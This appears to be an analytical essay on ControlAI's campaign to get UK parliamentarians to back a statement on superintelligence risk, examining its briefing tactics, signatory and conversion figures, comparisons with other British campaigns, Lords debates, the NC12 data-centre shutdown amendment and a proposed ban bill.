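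She also wants lawmakers to be able to repeat every main point. Anyone who signs will have to explain why to constituents and colleagues, and hearing a compelling pitch from nice people won't be enough of a reason. A lawmaker may find a dense argument persuasive in the meeting but forget it a week later.

The January debate suggests that legislators do remember her points. Lord Clement-Jones told peers that AI systems are "grown" and quoted the 3%, and Lord Hunt and Baroness Foster thanked ControlAI for its support. But the debate is an easy test of memory, because peers could have been working from notes, and Lord Clement-Jones may have already known the points from his nine years co-chairing Parliament's cross-party group on AI.

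The message is the same for every party. García Martínez had expected meetings with Labour and Conservative members to feel different, but found that party mattered less than whether someone had studied computer science, worked on a problem that requires international cooperation, such as climate change, or had a child in the technology industry. She argues that an advocate who tells each party what it wants to hear will lose people's trust, because the inconsistency will become obvious.

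She keeps about 80% of the pitch the same in each meeting and uses the rest to test new arguments, watching for when a parliamentarian writes something down or stops paying attention. She also readily says when a question is outside her expertise, because she thinks an honest "I'm not sure" is disarming among so many confident people trying to influence lawmakers.

This is sensible advice from someone with a lot of practice, but she has no way of knowing which parts of it matter. She never gave half of the parliamentarians a different opening to see whether fewer of them signed. If they sign mainly because of the statement's list of names, she would get much the same results even if the rest of the pitch were mediocre.

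### Whether to say "extinction"

ControlAI uses the word "superintelligence" in its meetings and in the text it asks lawmakers to sign. Others who worry about the same risk prefer to talk to politicians about job losses, deepfakes or terrorists who use AI to make biological weapons. Before the UK campaign began, Alfour writes, many experts warned ControlAI that it could not talk to politicians about extinction or superintelligence, and some recommended "current issues" instead.

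ControlAI's first reason for ignoring them is honesty. García Martínez says that parliamentarians deserve the truth, and that an advocate who believes humanity may die out helps nobody by hiding that belief. ControlAI adds that silence is self-defeating, because if everyone who knows about a danger agrees not to mention it, their silence keeps others from believing in it or acting on it.

Soares, in *Isn't it smarter to avoid talking about extinction?*, also gives practical reasons for talking about extinction. People notice when a speaker's argument isn't about their real concern, and stop trusting the speaker. Measures against deepfakes or bioterrorism wouldn't stop anyone from building superintelligence. There may also be too little time to start with familiar problems and gradually lead people to the unfamiliar one.

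He also thinks politicians are more ready for the subject than advocates assume. At one dinner, the boldest warning other guests would give an elected official was that AI might help Iran with nuclear material. The official replied that he worried about superintelligence wiping out humanity, and that it could start in as little as three years.

Soares's other evidence comes from seeking endorsements for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky. They approached about seven national security professionals. Five praised it strongly, one gave a qualified statement and one had no time. But most of the elected officials they asked declined to comment, and no member of Congress who praised the book privately was yet willing to do so publicly. Soares's evidence is therefore stronger for private conversation than for getting legislators to put their names on a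 public list, which is what ControlAI needs.

Those who prefer milder language have mostly studied the public. In *From catastrophic to concrete*, a paper the Seismic Foundation was one of the organisations behind, Trippenbach and colleagues (2025) write that campaigns about existential risk have not produced sustained mobilisation, and that public concern rises when the message is about nearer harms such as lost jobs. They offer three psychological explanations: people avoid reminders of their own death, misjudge how fast exponential growth is, and struggle to engage with information unconnected to their own lives.

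*Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* compares PauseAI's biggest ever protest, which drew about 300 people in London in February 2026, with a petition against a data centre in a small Pennsylvania town, which collected over 1,800 signatures around the same time and ended the project. The comparison isn't fair, because signing a petition takes much less effort than going to a march. It is also about crowds, and a legislator who has set aside 45 minutes and can ask questions may not react like someone scrolling past an advertisement. García Martínez deliberately works with the listener's discomfort. But the same legislator has to face voters afterwards, and those voters may well react as Trippenbach and colleagues describe.

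The two sides also disagree about the lesson of SB 1047, a bill that would have required AI companies to report on safety and that California's governor vetoed in 2024. Soares had urged its drafters to be much more explicit about extinction. One drafter took the veto as proof that he was wrong, since even the mild version had been too controversial. Soares drew the opposite lesson, because he thinks politicians such as Ted Cruz and J.D. Vance opposed regulation after mistaking AI for a normal young industry, and nobody had made clear to them that lives were at stake. He concedes that the episode fits both views.

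A critic in the discussion of Soares's essay thinks a stronger bill would have been easier to attack, and that Washington has become more receptive almost entirely because AI has improved. Soares replies that congressional staffers were already receptive when he began meeting them in the summer of 2023. Another participant, who puts the chance of disaster at about 25%, won't campaign simply to "stop", because a badly designed halt could make things worse. This person compares such a campaign to that of the Iranian leftists who confidently called for the end of the Shah's rule without knowing what would follow.

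Some of the disagreement is about timing and tone. Torres tells advocates not to "lead with doom", yet the first document in that meeting plan is the list of people who signed a statement about extinction. García Martínez also mentions extinction almost immediately, but attributes the warning to Hinton and Altman. Both accept that a stranger who announces the end of the world won't persuade legislators, but neither follows the cautious side's advice to talk about something else.

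Alfour regards the UK signatures as proof that the experts were wrong, and they do disprove the claim that no politician would sign. They don't show that "extinction" worked better than a milder word would have, because ControlAI never tried one. For a rough comparison, a commenter on his essay counted 35 MPs among ControlAI's 112 supporters at the time. A parliamentary motion of 3 February on chatbots' harm to children and vulnerable adults, which didn't mention extinction, had the support of 33 MPs.

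## The pledge and the conversion rate

The four-sentence campaign statement opens by reporting that Nobel Prize winners, AI scientists and heads of AI companies "have stated" that reducing the risk of extinction should be a global priority. It then says that specialised AI, such as systems used in science and medicine, boosts growth and public services, while superintelligent AI "would compromise national and global security". It ends by saying that the UK can have the benefits and limit the risks by "delivering on its promise" to introduce binding regulation on the most powerful systems.

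It is a pledge only in a loose sense, because signatories don't promise to vote, speak or do anything else.

### What signatories agree to

In the pledge, the word "extinction" appears only in the sentence about what other people have said. A parliamentarian who signs agrees that Hinton, Bengio and Altman issued a warning, which is a matter of public record, but need not share their fear. García Martínez wrote in May 2025 that signatories had "acknowledged the concern" about extinction, which is accurate but weaker than saying they share it.

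Staffers and MPs predicted that nobody would sign, and García Martínez admits that she sometimes believed them. They were wrong, perhaps because the sentence lets politicians pass on an alarming claim under the names of Nobel laureates, which is much safer than making the claim themselves.

The strongest claim signatories make in their own name is that superintelligence would compromise security. "Would" is stronger than "could", but the statement doesn't define superintelligence, give a date or explain how the harm would happen. A peer who worries about hackers, or about China building superintelligence first, can sign as readily as one who expects superintelligence to kill everyone.

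Labour had already promised regulation in its 2024 manifesto, with binding rules for the few companies developing the most powerful models. In a reply to a reader, García Martínez says she asks Labour members to keep that commitment and Conservatives to hold the government to it. This makes the statement easy for both to sign, because a Labour MP is repeating party policy and an opposition MP can point out that the government hasn't delivered.

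ControlAI wants much more than its signatories have endorsed. In the same reply, García Martínez describes an independent regulator that would issue three kinds of licence. Developers would need one to train any model using more than 10^25 arithmetic operations, large cloud computing providers for their hardware, and companies to build applications that make a licensed model more capable. The regulator could also prohibit superintelligence, self-improving AI, and AI that connects to outside networks. The statement mentions none of this, so signing it does not amount to supporting a ban. Stan (2026) reported in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* that more than 70 MPs and peers did ask for a ban in September 2026, but in a separate letter.

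Because the statement is so short, supporters can read their own priorities into it. In *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat?* (Ahmed, 2026), Baroness Berger, a signatory who speaks for the campaign, says that success for her would include guardrails, formal recognition of superintelligence as a security threat, and "serious and significant investment in UK sovereign AI capabilities". She can want more British AI and no superintelligence without contradiction, since the statement praises specialised systems. But it isn't clear from her signature whether she would accept a ban that also held back general-purpose AI in Britain.

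### Who has signed

According to lgonza and the co-author, the campaign had 125 signatories on 5 May 2026, 93 at Westminster and 32 in the devolved legislatures. Outsiders can check this total, unlike the number of briefings, because ControlAI publishes the names. Its list that month contained 120 different people: 44 MPs, 44 peers and 32 devolved members. One MP, Kim Johnson, appeared twice. The five missing names are probably recent signatories whom ControlAI had not yet added.

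The list doesn't include parties, so these counts use the party for which each of the 44 MPs won their seat in 2024. Labour won just over 400 seats, and 25 of those MPs have signed. So have 3 of the 121 Conservatives and 1 of the 72 Liberal Democrats. A much larger share of the smaller parties' MPs have signed, including all four from Plaid Cymru, the four Greens elected in 2024 and five of the nine from the Scottish National Party. The remaining two signatories represent Northern Irish parties.

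ControlAI can fairly call this cross-party support. However, it has won over 13 of the 17 MPs from three small parties but fewer than one in 20 from the three largest, which together have nearly all the votes in the Commons.

Some signatories may also no longer be lawmakers. Of the 32 devolved signatories, 25 came from the Scottish and Welsh parliaments, which both held elections on 7 May 2026, two days after lgonza and the co-author counted the signatories. Unless ControlAI removed those who retired or lost, that summer's total of "more than 125" included former members.

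### From one in three to about one in two

In May 2025, García Martínez reported that one in three of the lawmakers she met had signed the pledge. Andrea (2026) put the share at about one in two for the period up to January 2026, and lgonza and a co-author put it at 48.5% for May.

They call this the conversion rate, a term from sales. The denominator is the number of politicians who met ControlAI and did not already support the campaign, and the numerator is the number of those who then signed. Both exclude anyone who signed by email without a meeting, or in person before the meeting began. This rule is sensible, and it gives a lower rate than the 78% that would come from dividing all 125 signatories by the roughly 160 meetings. But lgonza and the co-author publish neither the numerator nor the denominator, though ControlAI probably has both, since the published rate includes a decimal place.

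The conversion rate could have risen from a third to a half without the briefings getting better. Signing has no deadline, so the rate among people already briefed can only go up. By mid-May 2025, García Martínez had briefed just over 70 parliamentarians, and about 24 had signed. If 48.5% of 160 had signed a year later, that makes about 78, or 54 more signatures after about 90 more briefings. If all 54 came from newly briefed people, the rate among them would be 60%. If 15 came from the earlier group, it would be 43%.

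Later invitations also reached a friendlier group, because supporters were by then introducing colleagues they thought might be interested. García Martínez didn't say in 2025 whether her one-in-three figure excluded people who had signed before meeting her, so the two rates may not measure quite the same thing.

A reader of *The spectre haunting the AI safety community* wondered whether ten times the money and staff could get a majority of MPs, 350 of the 650, to sign. Even if ControlAI briefed every MP and 48.5% signed, it would have 315 signatures, just short of the 326 needed for a majority. The number would probably be lower, since the MPs who have so far ignored its emails are unlikely to be as receptive as those who accepted. To reach a majority, the campaign would need many signatures from MPs it had never briefed.

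### Where the other signatures came from

lgonza and a co-author write that the 125 signatories "came from 160+ meetings", but this conflicts with their conversion rate of 48.5%. At that rate, 160 meetings would produce about 78 signatories, so about 47 others, more than a third of the total, must have signed without first having a briefing.

The real number is probably higher, because the 160 meetings are unlikely to have been with 160 different parliamentarians. One in ten of García Martínez's introductory briefings was with staff only. If the same is true of the 160 meetings, briefings led to about 70 signatures, and the other 55 came about in some other way.

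The exclusions could in principle explain the whole gap. Somebody who emails ControlAI to offer support without having a meeting counts toward the 125 but doesn't affect the 48.5%. But ControlAI hasn't said how many people did this, or why. lgonza and the co-author estimate that constituents' emails account for 5 to 10 signatures. Some members may have signed after a briefing that only their staff attended, but even if all 14 of García Martínez's staff-only briefings led to a signature, 30 or more signatures would remain unexplained.

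The devolved legislatures provide the clearest sign that some people signed the pledge without a briefing. About 31 of García Martínez's 140 briefings were with devolved members or their staff, yet 32 devolved members signed. Either nearly every briefing led to a signature, or many of the signatories were never briefed. If the devolved briefings led to signatures at the average rate, they produced about 15 of the 32.

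ControlAI may still deserve credit for these signatures, since a member who signs because a colleague did is responding to the campaign, and the colleague may have been briefed. But including them changes the estimate of what a briefing achieves. lgonza and the co-author divide all 125 signatories among roughly three full-time advisers over 16 months and get about 31 per adviser per year. Counting only the 78 who could have signed after a briefing gives about 20.

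### Eight other campaigns

lgonza and the co-author wanted to know whether 125 signatories in 16 months is a lot, so they compared ControlAI with eight other British campaigns. They conclude that it recruits about as fast as any of them, with fewer resources and fewer advantages, and that giving it more money would be among the most cost-effective ways to reduce the risk of extinction.

The two writers are open about their ties to ControlAI, and their organisation, Torchbearer Community, helps run part of the campaign. It says that its online tool, together with ControlAI, has sent lawmakers 140,000 messages. The writers invited criticism to offset this conflict of interest. No reader had commented on the post by June 2026, but the published figures are detailed enough for others to check.

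Two of the eight campaigns provide little evidence about recruiting legislators, because Greenpeace's Climate Vote collected pledges from voters and the Palestine Solidarity Campaign collected them from local councillors. The Palestine Solidarity Campaign signed up 1,152 councillors in two months, about 6.8% of the total, which lgonza and the co-author compare with 8.9% of parliamentarians for ControlAI. ControlAI's figure is 125 signatories divided by about 1,400 people, roughly the membership of the two Houses at Westminster, but a quarter of those signatories sit elsewhere. Including all the devolved legislatures lowers the share to about 7%, almost the same as the councillors'.

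The other six are closer matches:

- **Zero Hour** has asked parliamentarians since 2020 to back a Climate and Nature Bill.
- **The People's Pledge** campaigned in 2011 for a referendum on leaving the European Union.
- **The Big Ask**, which Friends of the Earth launched in 2005, sought a binding climate law and got the Climate Change Act of 2008.
- **The Conservative Environment Network** asks Conservative MPs to affiliate to a set of environmental principles.
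- **The Net Zero Scrutiny Group** is a group of Conservative MPs who wrote open letters against climate targets.
- **Results UK**, a charity that works on international development, counts the members of the informal parliamentary groups it supports.

The table shows their rates, recalculated from figures given by lgonza and the co-author. A staff-month is one month of full-time work by someone who deals with parliamentarians. Most of the staff numbers are estimates, so the results are ranges.

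| Campaign | Supporters | Per month | Per staff-month | MPs per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ControlAI | 125 in 16 months | 7.8 | 2.6 | 35 |
| Zero Hour | 246 in 5.5 years | 3.7 | 1.9 to 3.7 | 35 |
| People's Pledge | 87 in 1 year | 7.3 | 1.5 to 2.4 | 87 |
| The Big Ask | 412 in 3.5 years | 9.8 | 0.5 to 1.0 | 118 |
| Net Zero Scrutiny Group | about 50 in 3 years | 1.4 | 0.7 to 2.8 | 17 |
| Conservative Environment Network | 130 at its peak, over 15 years | 0.7 | 0.1 to 0.2 | 9 |
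| Results UK | 375 in 40 years | 0.8 | 0.1 | unknown |

ControlAI does well on this measure, but it doesn't stand out as much as lgonza and the co-author suggest. They write that ControlAI's briefings produced more supporters per staff member than Zero Hour's grassroots campaign. This is true only if Zero Hour had more than about 1.4 full-time people working on Parliament, and they estimate that it had "~1-2", so the two campaigns are too close to rank.

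ControlAI's lead over the People's Pledge disappears when only MPs are counted. The People's Pledge signed up 87 MPs in a year, and ControlAI signed up about 46 in 16 months. Zero Hour added MPs at the same yearly rate as ControlAI, over more than five years. The comparison is slightly unfair to ControlAI, whose advisers gave more than half their briefings to peers and devolved members. But MPs' support matters most, because no bill can become law unless the Commons agrees to it.

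The Big Ask also gathered supporters faster than it appears. Its 412 supporters signed an early day motion, a formal expression of opinion that MPs can add their names to. Such a motion lapses at the end of the parliamentary session, so they must have signed within about 18 months of the launch rather than over three and a half years. That is 23 a month, three times ControlAI's rate, though Friends of the Earth had a staff of well over 100 and some 200,000 people writing to their MPs.

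Counting only parliamentary staff also leaves out a lot of work. Most of Zero Hour's team of about 15 were volunteers, and constituents did much of the persuading. ControlAI had 9 to 15 employees, some of whom ran the email tools and dealt with journalists. The People's Pledge had a total staff of 4 to 6. It recruited roughly 15 to 22 parliamentarians per staff member per year, while ControlAI recruited 6 to 10. lgonza and the co-author say the People's Pledge had "substantially greater resources". That may be true of money, since a wealthy businessman chaired it, but they give no budget for either campaign.

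Yearly averages also favour young campaigns, because the people who are easiest to persuade sign early, and the average for a decades-old campaign includes many slower months. ControlAI's own average has started to fall because it gained few visible supporters between May and the end of July 2026. A fair test would compare each campaign's first 16 months, but lgonza and the co-author don't have month-by-month figures for the other campaigns.

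### When did the campaign start?

ControlAI's rate also depends on the start date used. lgonza and the co-author count from December 2024, but ControlAI says its systematic briefings began in November, and García Martínez was already asking parliamentarians to support the statement in September.

| Start of campaign | Months to 5 May 2026 | Signatories per year | Per adviser per year |
|---|---|---|---|
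| September 2024 | 20 | 75 | 25 |
| November 2024 | 18 | 83 | 28 |
| December 2024 | 17 | 88 | 29 |
| As lgonza calculates it | 16 | 94 | 31 |

The 16-month period assumes the campaign began at the very end of December. Counting from September cuts the yearly rate by a fifth and puts ControlAI behind the People's Pledge, even with peers and devolved members included. September is the better starting point for this comparison because any group copying the campaign would also have to spend time finding an explanation that works.

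### Does novelty make up for it?

lgonza and the co-author's answer to comparisons like these is that ControlAI had a much harder subject. Zero Hour started twelve years after the Climate Change Act, when the UK already had a net zero target and MPs had declared a climate emergency. The People's Pledge had Boris Johnson's signature within ten days. ControlAI had no founders from inside Parliament, no existing relationships there, no celebrities and no long-established organisation behind it. As far as the two writers could find, only one sitting legislator anywhere, the US congressman Ted Lieu, had signed a statement about extinction from AI. They add that technology companies were meeting ministers far more often than ControlAI was.

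Most MPs had an opinion about Europe long before the People's Pledge began in 2011, but few in 2024 had thought about superintelligence. A briefer who has to explain the problem before asking for anything will get through fewer meetings than one who only has to ask. A campaign that matches the People's Pledge under those conditions has arguably done better.

lgonza and the co-author describe ControlAI's demand as the first of its kind. But the statement's signatories ask the government to deliver on a promise, which means that somebody in government had already accepted the idea. The reference to extinction was new, though the signatories only report that others have made that claim.

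The two writers also apply their standards unevenly. They say that the People's Pledge had existing public opinion to draw on, citing a poll in which 61% of people supported a referendum, and that ControlAI had none. Yet within months of starting, García Martínez was showing parliamentarians a poll in which 79% supported an AI regulator. Voters felt more strongly about Europe than about AI regulators, but if a poll taken before any campaigning counts as an advantage for the People's Pledge, it should count as one for ControlAI too.

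Novelty can also make signing easier. In 2024 no party opposed the statement or told its MPs to avoid it, and no large group of voters was against it. In October 2011, by contrast, 81 Conservative MPs defied their party's instructions by voting for a referendum. lgonza and the co-author rate the People's Pledge as a "moderate" request and ControlAI's as a "high" one. It's hard to see why, when the People's Pledge asked MPs to take sides on an issue that was dividing a governing party. They also call the Big Ask's motion a low commitment because it only involves adding a name to a list, but the same is true of ControlAI's statement.

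A campaign about another unfamiliar technology, launched before most legislators had heard of the technology, would better test the argument from novelty. The writers chose their eight campaigns for variety, and all of them are well known and fairly successful, but none is about a technology.

They acknowledge that some signatories might have come to similar views without ControlAI, but they think it was the main cause, because no other country has had as many legislators publicly acknowledge the risk. That inference is reasonable, although the UK also hosted the first AI safety summit in 2023 and has a government institute that tests AI models for dangers, so its politicians had more reason than most to take an interest.

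### What readers made of the signatures

Alfour, who calls himself the originator of the Direct Institutional Plan in *The spectre haunting the AI safety community*, presented the signatures as evidence that the plan works. Several readers disagreed. The most persistent doubted that 35 signatories out of 650 MPs, the count at the time, was impressive. This critic searched for what five of the signatories had said about AI. One, Ben Lake, had given a speech on the dangers of superintelligence. For the other four, the critic found either nothing or only remarks on deepfakes, sexualised images and the climate impact of data centres.

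Alfour replied that the essay was meant to prove the experts wrong about talk of extinction, not to report on ControlAI's effectiveness. He also pointed to the two debates in the House of Lords. The critic answered that the Lords debate five to ten subjects every working day. The critic added that the essay does more than disprove a prediction, because it claims that ControlAI's approach is better than testing AI models or working inside government, and that this claim needs evidence that the approach achieves more.

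The critic is right about this, because we can't tell from 125 names whether the same money would have done more elsewhere. But some people who do similar work were impressed. The head of CeSIA, a French organisation that also tries to raise awareness of AI risks, said getting two debates was an achievement.

Another reader distinguished "fake" political actions, such as signing a vague statement, from "real" ones, such as passing a law that stops companies from making a lot of money. The reader argued that telling people about a danger may be enough to get them to take fake actions, but that they must adopt a whole view of the world before they take real ones. Alfour thought this was hindsight, since people had not expected the signatures either, and asked what "real" meant beyond "hasn't been done yet". He wrote that he aims for a series of public actions "of increasing difficulty and importance",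 with a signature near the beginning.

That plan is sensible, but it makes the conversion rate less informative than it looks. A rate of one in two for the easiest step is a poor guide to the rate for the next, because people who would refuse a harder request have had no reason to drop out yet.

A reader of García Martínez's first article had a different worry, that if a short meeting about a frightening possibility could get officials to act, lobbyists with something pleasant to offer should get more from them. Another reader replied that this would follow only if parliamentarians were swayed by whoever reached them first. There is little evidence either way, because no one has asked the signatories a year later what they remember or whether they would sign again.

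Their public remarks are a partial substitute. lgonza and the co-author credit the briefings with 20 public statements about extinction risk from superintelligence. Even if each statement came from a different signatory, fewer than one in six signatories would have made one, close to the one in five the critic found by searching for a handful of MPs.

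## What UK parliamentarians did next

Signing ControlAI's campaign statement has no legal effect. An MP or peer who wants to go further has to use a parliamentary procedure. Most of the procedures open to members outside the government can force a minister to answer but not the government to act. Between December 2025 and September 2026, parliamentarians raised superintelligence in five ways.

| Method | How it works | Can it change the law? |
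|---|---|---|
| Written or oral question | A minister has to answer on the record | No |
| Short debate | Members speak, often for about an hour, and a minister replies without a vote | No |
| Amendment to a government bill | A member proposes new wording, which goes into the bill if the House agrees | Yes, but a government with a majority can defeat it |
| Ten Minute Rule bill | A backbench MP makes a ten-minute case for a new law, and the bill then waits for debating time | Yes, but it very rarely does without government support |
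| Open letter | Members write to the prime minister, who need not reply | No |

On 3 December 2025 Kanishka Narayan, a junior technology minister, said in a written answer that there was considerable uncertainty about superintelligence but that its possible development "must be taken seriously" (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2025). A week later Iqbal Mohamed, an independent MP, opened a debate on AI safety in Westminster Hall, the Commons' second debating room. MPs can't vote there on the subject of a debate (Parallel Parliament, 2025).

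García Martínez counts MPs' speeches and articles from that month among the signs that ControlAI's message was spreading. But PauseAI UK (2026) told the MPs examining a cyber security bill that it had helped organise the Westminster Hall debate. It had also coordinated a letter about AI companies' safety commitments, which over 60 politicians signed. ControlAI may have briefed some of the MPs who spoke in December, but it wasn't solely responsible for getting them to speak.

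Alex Sobel, the Labour MP who later introduced the bill to ban superintelligence, wrote one of that month's articles, *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation* (Sobel, 2025). He argued that the AI law Labour had promised should make it illegal to pursue superintelligence, and suggested that the AI Security Institute, the government body that tests advanced models, could enforce it.

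### The Lords debate of 8 January

Lord Fairfax of Cameron, a Conservative, opened the first of two Lords debates on the subject. He asked what ministers were doing to keep advanced AI controllable, after the head of MI5, the domestic security service, warned that future systems might evade human oversight. The House of Lords Library prepared a briefing for the peers taking part.

According to the transcript on Parallel Parliament (2026), Lord Fairfax thanked ControlAI for its support in preparing his speech. He asked the government to recognise publicly that superintelligence threatens humanity with extinction, to prevent its development in the UK, and to champion an international ban, all of which are ControlAI's own aims. But he told peers that he had first spoken on the subject in his twenties, after reading a book about it, and had raised it again two years before this debate, so ControlAI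 probably influenced his requests more than his concern about the subject.

Peers raised several points from the briefings. Lord Fairfax and Lord Goldsmith quoted the 2023 statement on extinction. Baroness Foster repeated that AI is grown, not built, and Lord Goldsmith quoted Amodei's 3%, including the "maybe". Baroness Ritchie said she understood, "thanks to helpful briefings by ControlAI policy advisers", that no technical solution was in sight. Her remark is the clearest evidence in either debate that a briefing gave a peer a particular belief, because she named its source.

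Lord Fairfax also said that Amodei put the chance of AI destroying humanity at 10% to 25%. Amodei's estimate was for something going catastrophically wrong on the scale of civilisation, which includes disasters that most people would survive.

Twelve peers spoke before the minister replied, but only Lord Fairfax and Lord Goldsmith explicitly called for a prohibition. Others raised different concerns. Baroness Kidron was more worried about Britain's dependence on American technology companies, and said that AI would escape control because people had designed systems in which "no one is responsible". Baroness Bennett, a Green, said she was sceptical of the hype about human-level AI, and cited experts who doubt that language models will ever reach it. She then discussed what happens to services that rely on AI when the power fails, as it had for 45,000 households in Berlin that week.

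Baroness Harding proposed an inquiry into AI modelled on the one that the philosopher Mary Warnock led into fertility research in the early 1980s. Warnock's inquiry recommended that scientists should not experiment on human embryos more than 14 days old. Scientists could then keep embryos alive for only a couple of days, so Parliament had a moral limit before the technology reached it. Baroness Harding wanted the AI inquiry to include philosophers and social scientists as well as engineers. Other peers took up the model later in the month.

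Lord Leong, replying for the government, said the MI5 warning was about responsibility and not "panic or science fiction scenarios". He pointed to the AI Security Institute, which had tested more than 30 advanced models, and to £15 million for research on keeping AI controllable. Lord Clement-Jones interrupted to ask whether regulating only the use of AI gave a "free pass" to companies developing general-purpose systems. Lord Leong answered that the government was still working out at which level to regulate, and that he personally doubted one bill could cover everything.

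### Ten peers on a moratorium

On 29 January Lord Hunt, a Labour peer, asked the government about an international moratorium on superintelligence. He had raised the subject at question time three days earlier. The government replied then that people still disagreed about what superintelligence meant and whether anyone could achieve it, according to Westminster Brief, a site that republishes parliamentary records.

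In the Hansard transcript, five of the ten peers who spoke before the minister favoured a moratorium or prohibition: Lord Hunt, Lord Strasburger, Baroness Foster, Lord Clement-Jones and the Bishop of Hereford. The other five had doubts, although most agreed that superintelligence could be dangerous.

Three of the doubters thought a moratorium would not work:

- **Baroness Neville-Jones**, a Conservative, called one "highly desirable" but said that the US would not regulate AI, or help others to, while Donald Trump was president. She wanted companies to report what they were researching.
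- **Lord Tarassenko** said a moratorium would be "unenforceable", a view he had reached after talking to colleagues at the AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute. He preferred Baroness Harding's inquiry, and asked ministers to consider legally compelling companies to submit their models for safety tests.
- **Lord Patel** said that moratoriums would not work, and that Britain should instead write measured rules alongside countries that had already begun to regulate, such as South Korea.

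Lord Hunt had anticipated this objection. He reminded peers that countries agreed to cut nuclear arms in the 1980s, during the Cold War, and signed the Chemical Weapons Convention in the 1990s. Lord Clement-Jones added the 1987 Montreal Protocol on chemicals that damage the ozone layer, and said every country had signed it within two years, though it took until 2009 for every country to ratify it. These treaties show that rivals can agree to give something up. But chemical companies were already developing substitutes for the ozone-damaging products, and nobody is offering AI companies a substitute for superintelligence that would earn as much.

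Lord Markham, a Conservative, raised a different objection, that a "one-sided moratorium" would restrict Britain. He thought that whoever built superintelligence first would probably win everything, and he worried more about North Korea or al-Qaeda building it first than about the West doing so. Lord Hunt had proposed an international agreement, so the objection applies better to a ban in one country, which is how Sobel's bill would start.

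Lord Stevenson, a Labour peer, was the only one to object on principle. He asked the minister to confirm that the government had no plan to suppress superintelligence, arguing that inquiry and discovery are part of human nature.

Baroness Lloyd, the minister, said she couldn't speculate about legislation before it was announced. She argued that Britain's resilience depends on competing in AI, since it matters who builds and influences the models, and said this was the way to keep the country "safest of all". Hersey (2026), in *UK govt counters AI superintelligence moratorium call with strategic safety push*, described this as a way of dismissing the moratorium. Her argument is a reasonable answer to the worry about depending on foreign companies, but it doesn't address Lord Hunt's claim that nobody, British or foreign, would be able to control the system.

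ControlAI had helped at least two of the speakers, and its influence is clear in their speeches. But the five doubters had also heard the warnings, and most of them accepted that the danger was real but didn't support a ban. Their position is a problem for any campaign that assumes lawmakers will support a ban once they understand the risk.

Five days later Baroness Berger, a signatory of the campaign statement, asked when the government expected superintelligence to arrive. Lord Leong replied that some experts expected AI to exceed human capabilities by 2030, with a significant effect on the economy and national security (Parallel Parliament, 2026). His reply was more concrete than the answer of 26 January, but it did not commit the government to anything new.

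### Amendment NC12

On 8 January Lord Goldsmith had asked whether data centres should have emergency shutdown mechanisms, as nuclear power plants do. In the first half of 2026 Sobel tried to put something similar into law by proposing new clause 12 (NC12) to the Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill. The government was already taking the bill through Parliament to strengthen the rules that protect essential services from cyber-attack and extend them to data centres. Most people came to know the clause as the "kill switch", the name used in Computer Weekly's *MPs propose ‘kill switch’ to shut down rogue AI systems*.

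The clause, which Sobel (2026), in *“Last-resort” powers in respect of data centres and AI models*, sets out in full, would have allowed the government to make regulations giving a minister the power to order the shutdown of a data centre or of an AI system running in one. The minister would have needed reasonable grounds to believe three things:

- Something had compromised the security or operation of an important computer network.
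- An AI system had caused or contributed to it, whether or not the system was acting autonomously.
- The result was a catastrophic risk, meaning a reasonable likelihood of large-scale disruption to essential services, serious damage to national security, or severe harm to human life.

Data centre operators would have had to install shutdown equipment, keep a secure line to the minister and hold regular drills. Failure to comply would have been an offence. The minister would have had to report to Parliament within seven days of using the power, and operators could have gone to the High Court, which could have cancelled the order or awarded compensation. The government would also have had to report every six months on possible causes of such emergencies, including "superintelligent AI".

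Eleven MPs co-sponsored the clause: seven from Labour, two Conservatives, Ben Lake of Plaid Cymru and Iqbal Mohamed. The clause was much more moderate than a ban, because it would have let companies keep building whatever they liked until something went wrong.

The wording also left a gap. The clause covered AI systems that a data centre had "used or deployed", which it defined as systems available to a substantial number of people in the UK or to providers of essential services. Read literally, the clause would not have covered a model that escaped from a company's laboratory before release, which is one of the cases that worries ControlAI most.

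MPs debated the clause on 16 June, along with many other amendments. Westminster Brief's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026) reproduces the start of Sobel's speech, in which he mentioned his degree in information systems and said that having data centres in Britain allows the government to regulate them. Melanie Ward, a Labour MP, made the fullest case about superintelligence. Hansard (2026) records her saying that such systems could begin to act outside human control, and that the country needed a way to turn them off but did not yet have one. Luke Myer, also Labour, supported last-resort powers over data centres but didn't mention superintelligence. His reason was a 2020 cyber-attack that had left 135,000 residents of his area without online council services.

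Narayan replied that the bill already let the government direct a regulated organisation when a threat to its network endangered national security. For example, the government could make the organisation "cease using and isolate an AI model". He said he shared the MPs' concerns and encouraged them to work with the government. Sobel asked for a meeting.

Narayan's answer covers the legal power to act but not the practical ability to do so. If an operator has no tested way to shut a system down quickly, a minister's order may come too late to help, which is why NC12 called for equipment and drills. Although the answer was a refusal, Narayan's example could help a future government that wanted to isolate a dangerous model, because UK courts can sometimes consult what a minister told Parliament about a bill when the wording of the law is ambiguous.

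The Commons never voted on NC12. According to Valerie Vaz MP's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill*, MPs voted on three other amendments that day and rejected them all, the closest by 162 to 246. The bill then passed without Sobel's clause and went to the Lords. Sobel would almost certainly have lost a vote, and holding one would have forced his Labour co-sponsors to choose between the clause and their party.

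*UK cyber bill ignores threats from AI, lawmakers warn* (Howse, 2026) reported that, in a debate on 14 July, parliamentarians complained of an "AI-shaped hole" in UK Parliament's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill*. Baroness Kidron and Lord Clement-Jones proposed an amendment to test whether the bill's definition of a digital service covered generative AI.

ControlAI's role in NC12 is unclear. The group hosts a copy of the clause on its website, which shows that it wanted people to read the clause but not that it wrote it. Sobel and Sir Desmond Swayne, one of the Conservative co-sponsors, also had information from the Joint Committee on Human Rights. *Human rights and the regulation of AI* (2025), a committee transcript, lists both among the members hearing evidence on AI that October. The committee also questioned Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist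 who has written a book about superintelligence, on what advanced AI could mean for humanity.

### The bill to ban superintelligence

ControlAI was clearly involved in Sobel's next attempt. MLex's *UK proposed law to ban superintelligent AI published by campaign group* (2026) reported on 7 September that ControlAI had drafted a bill and that Sobel would propose it the next day.

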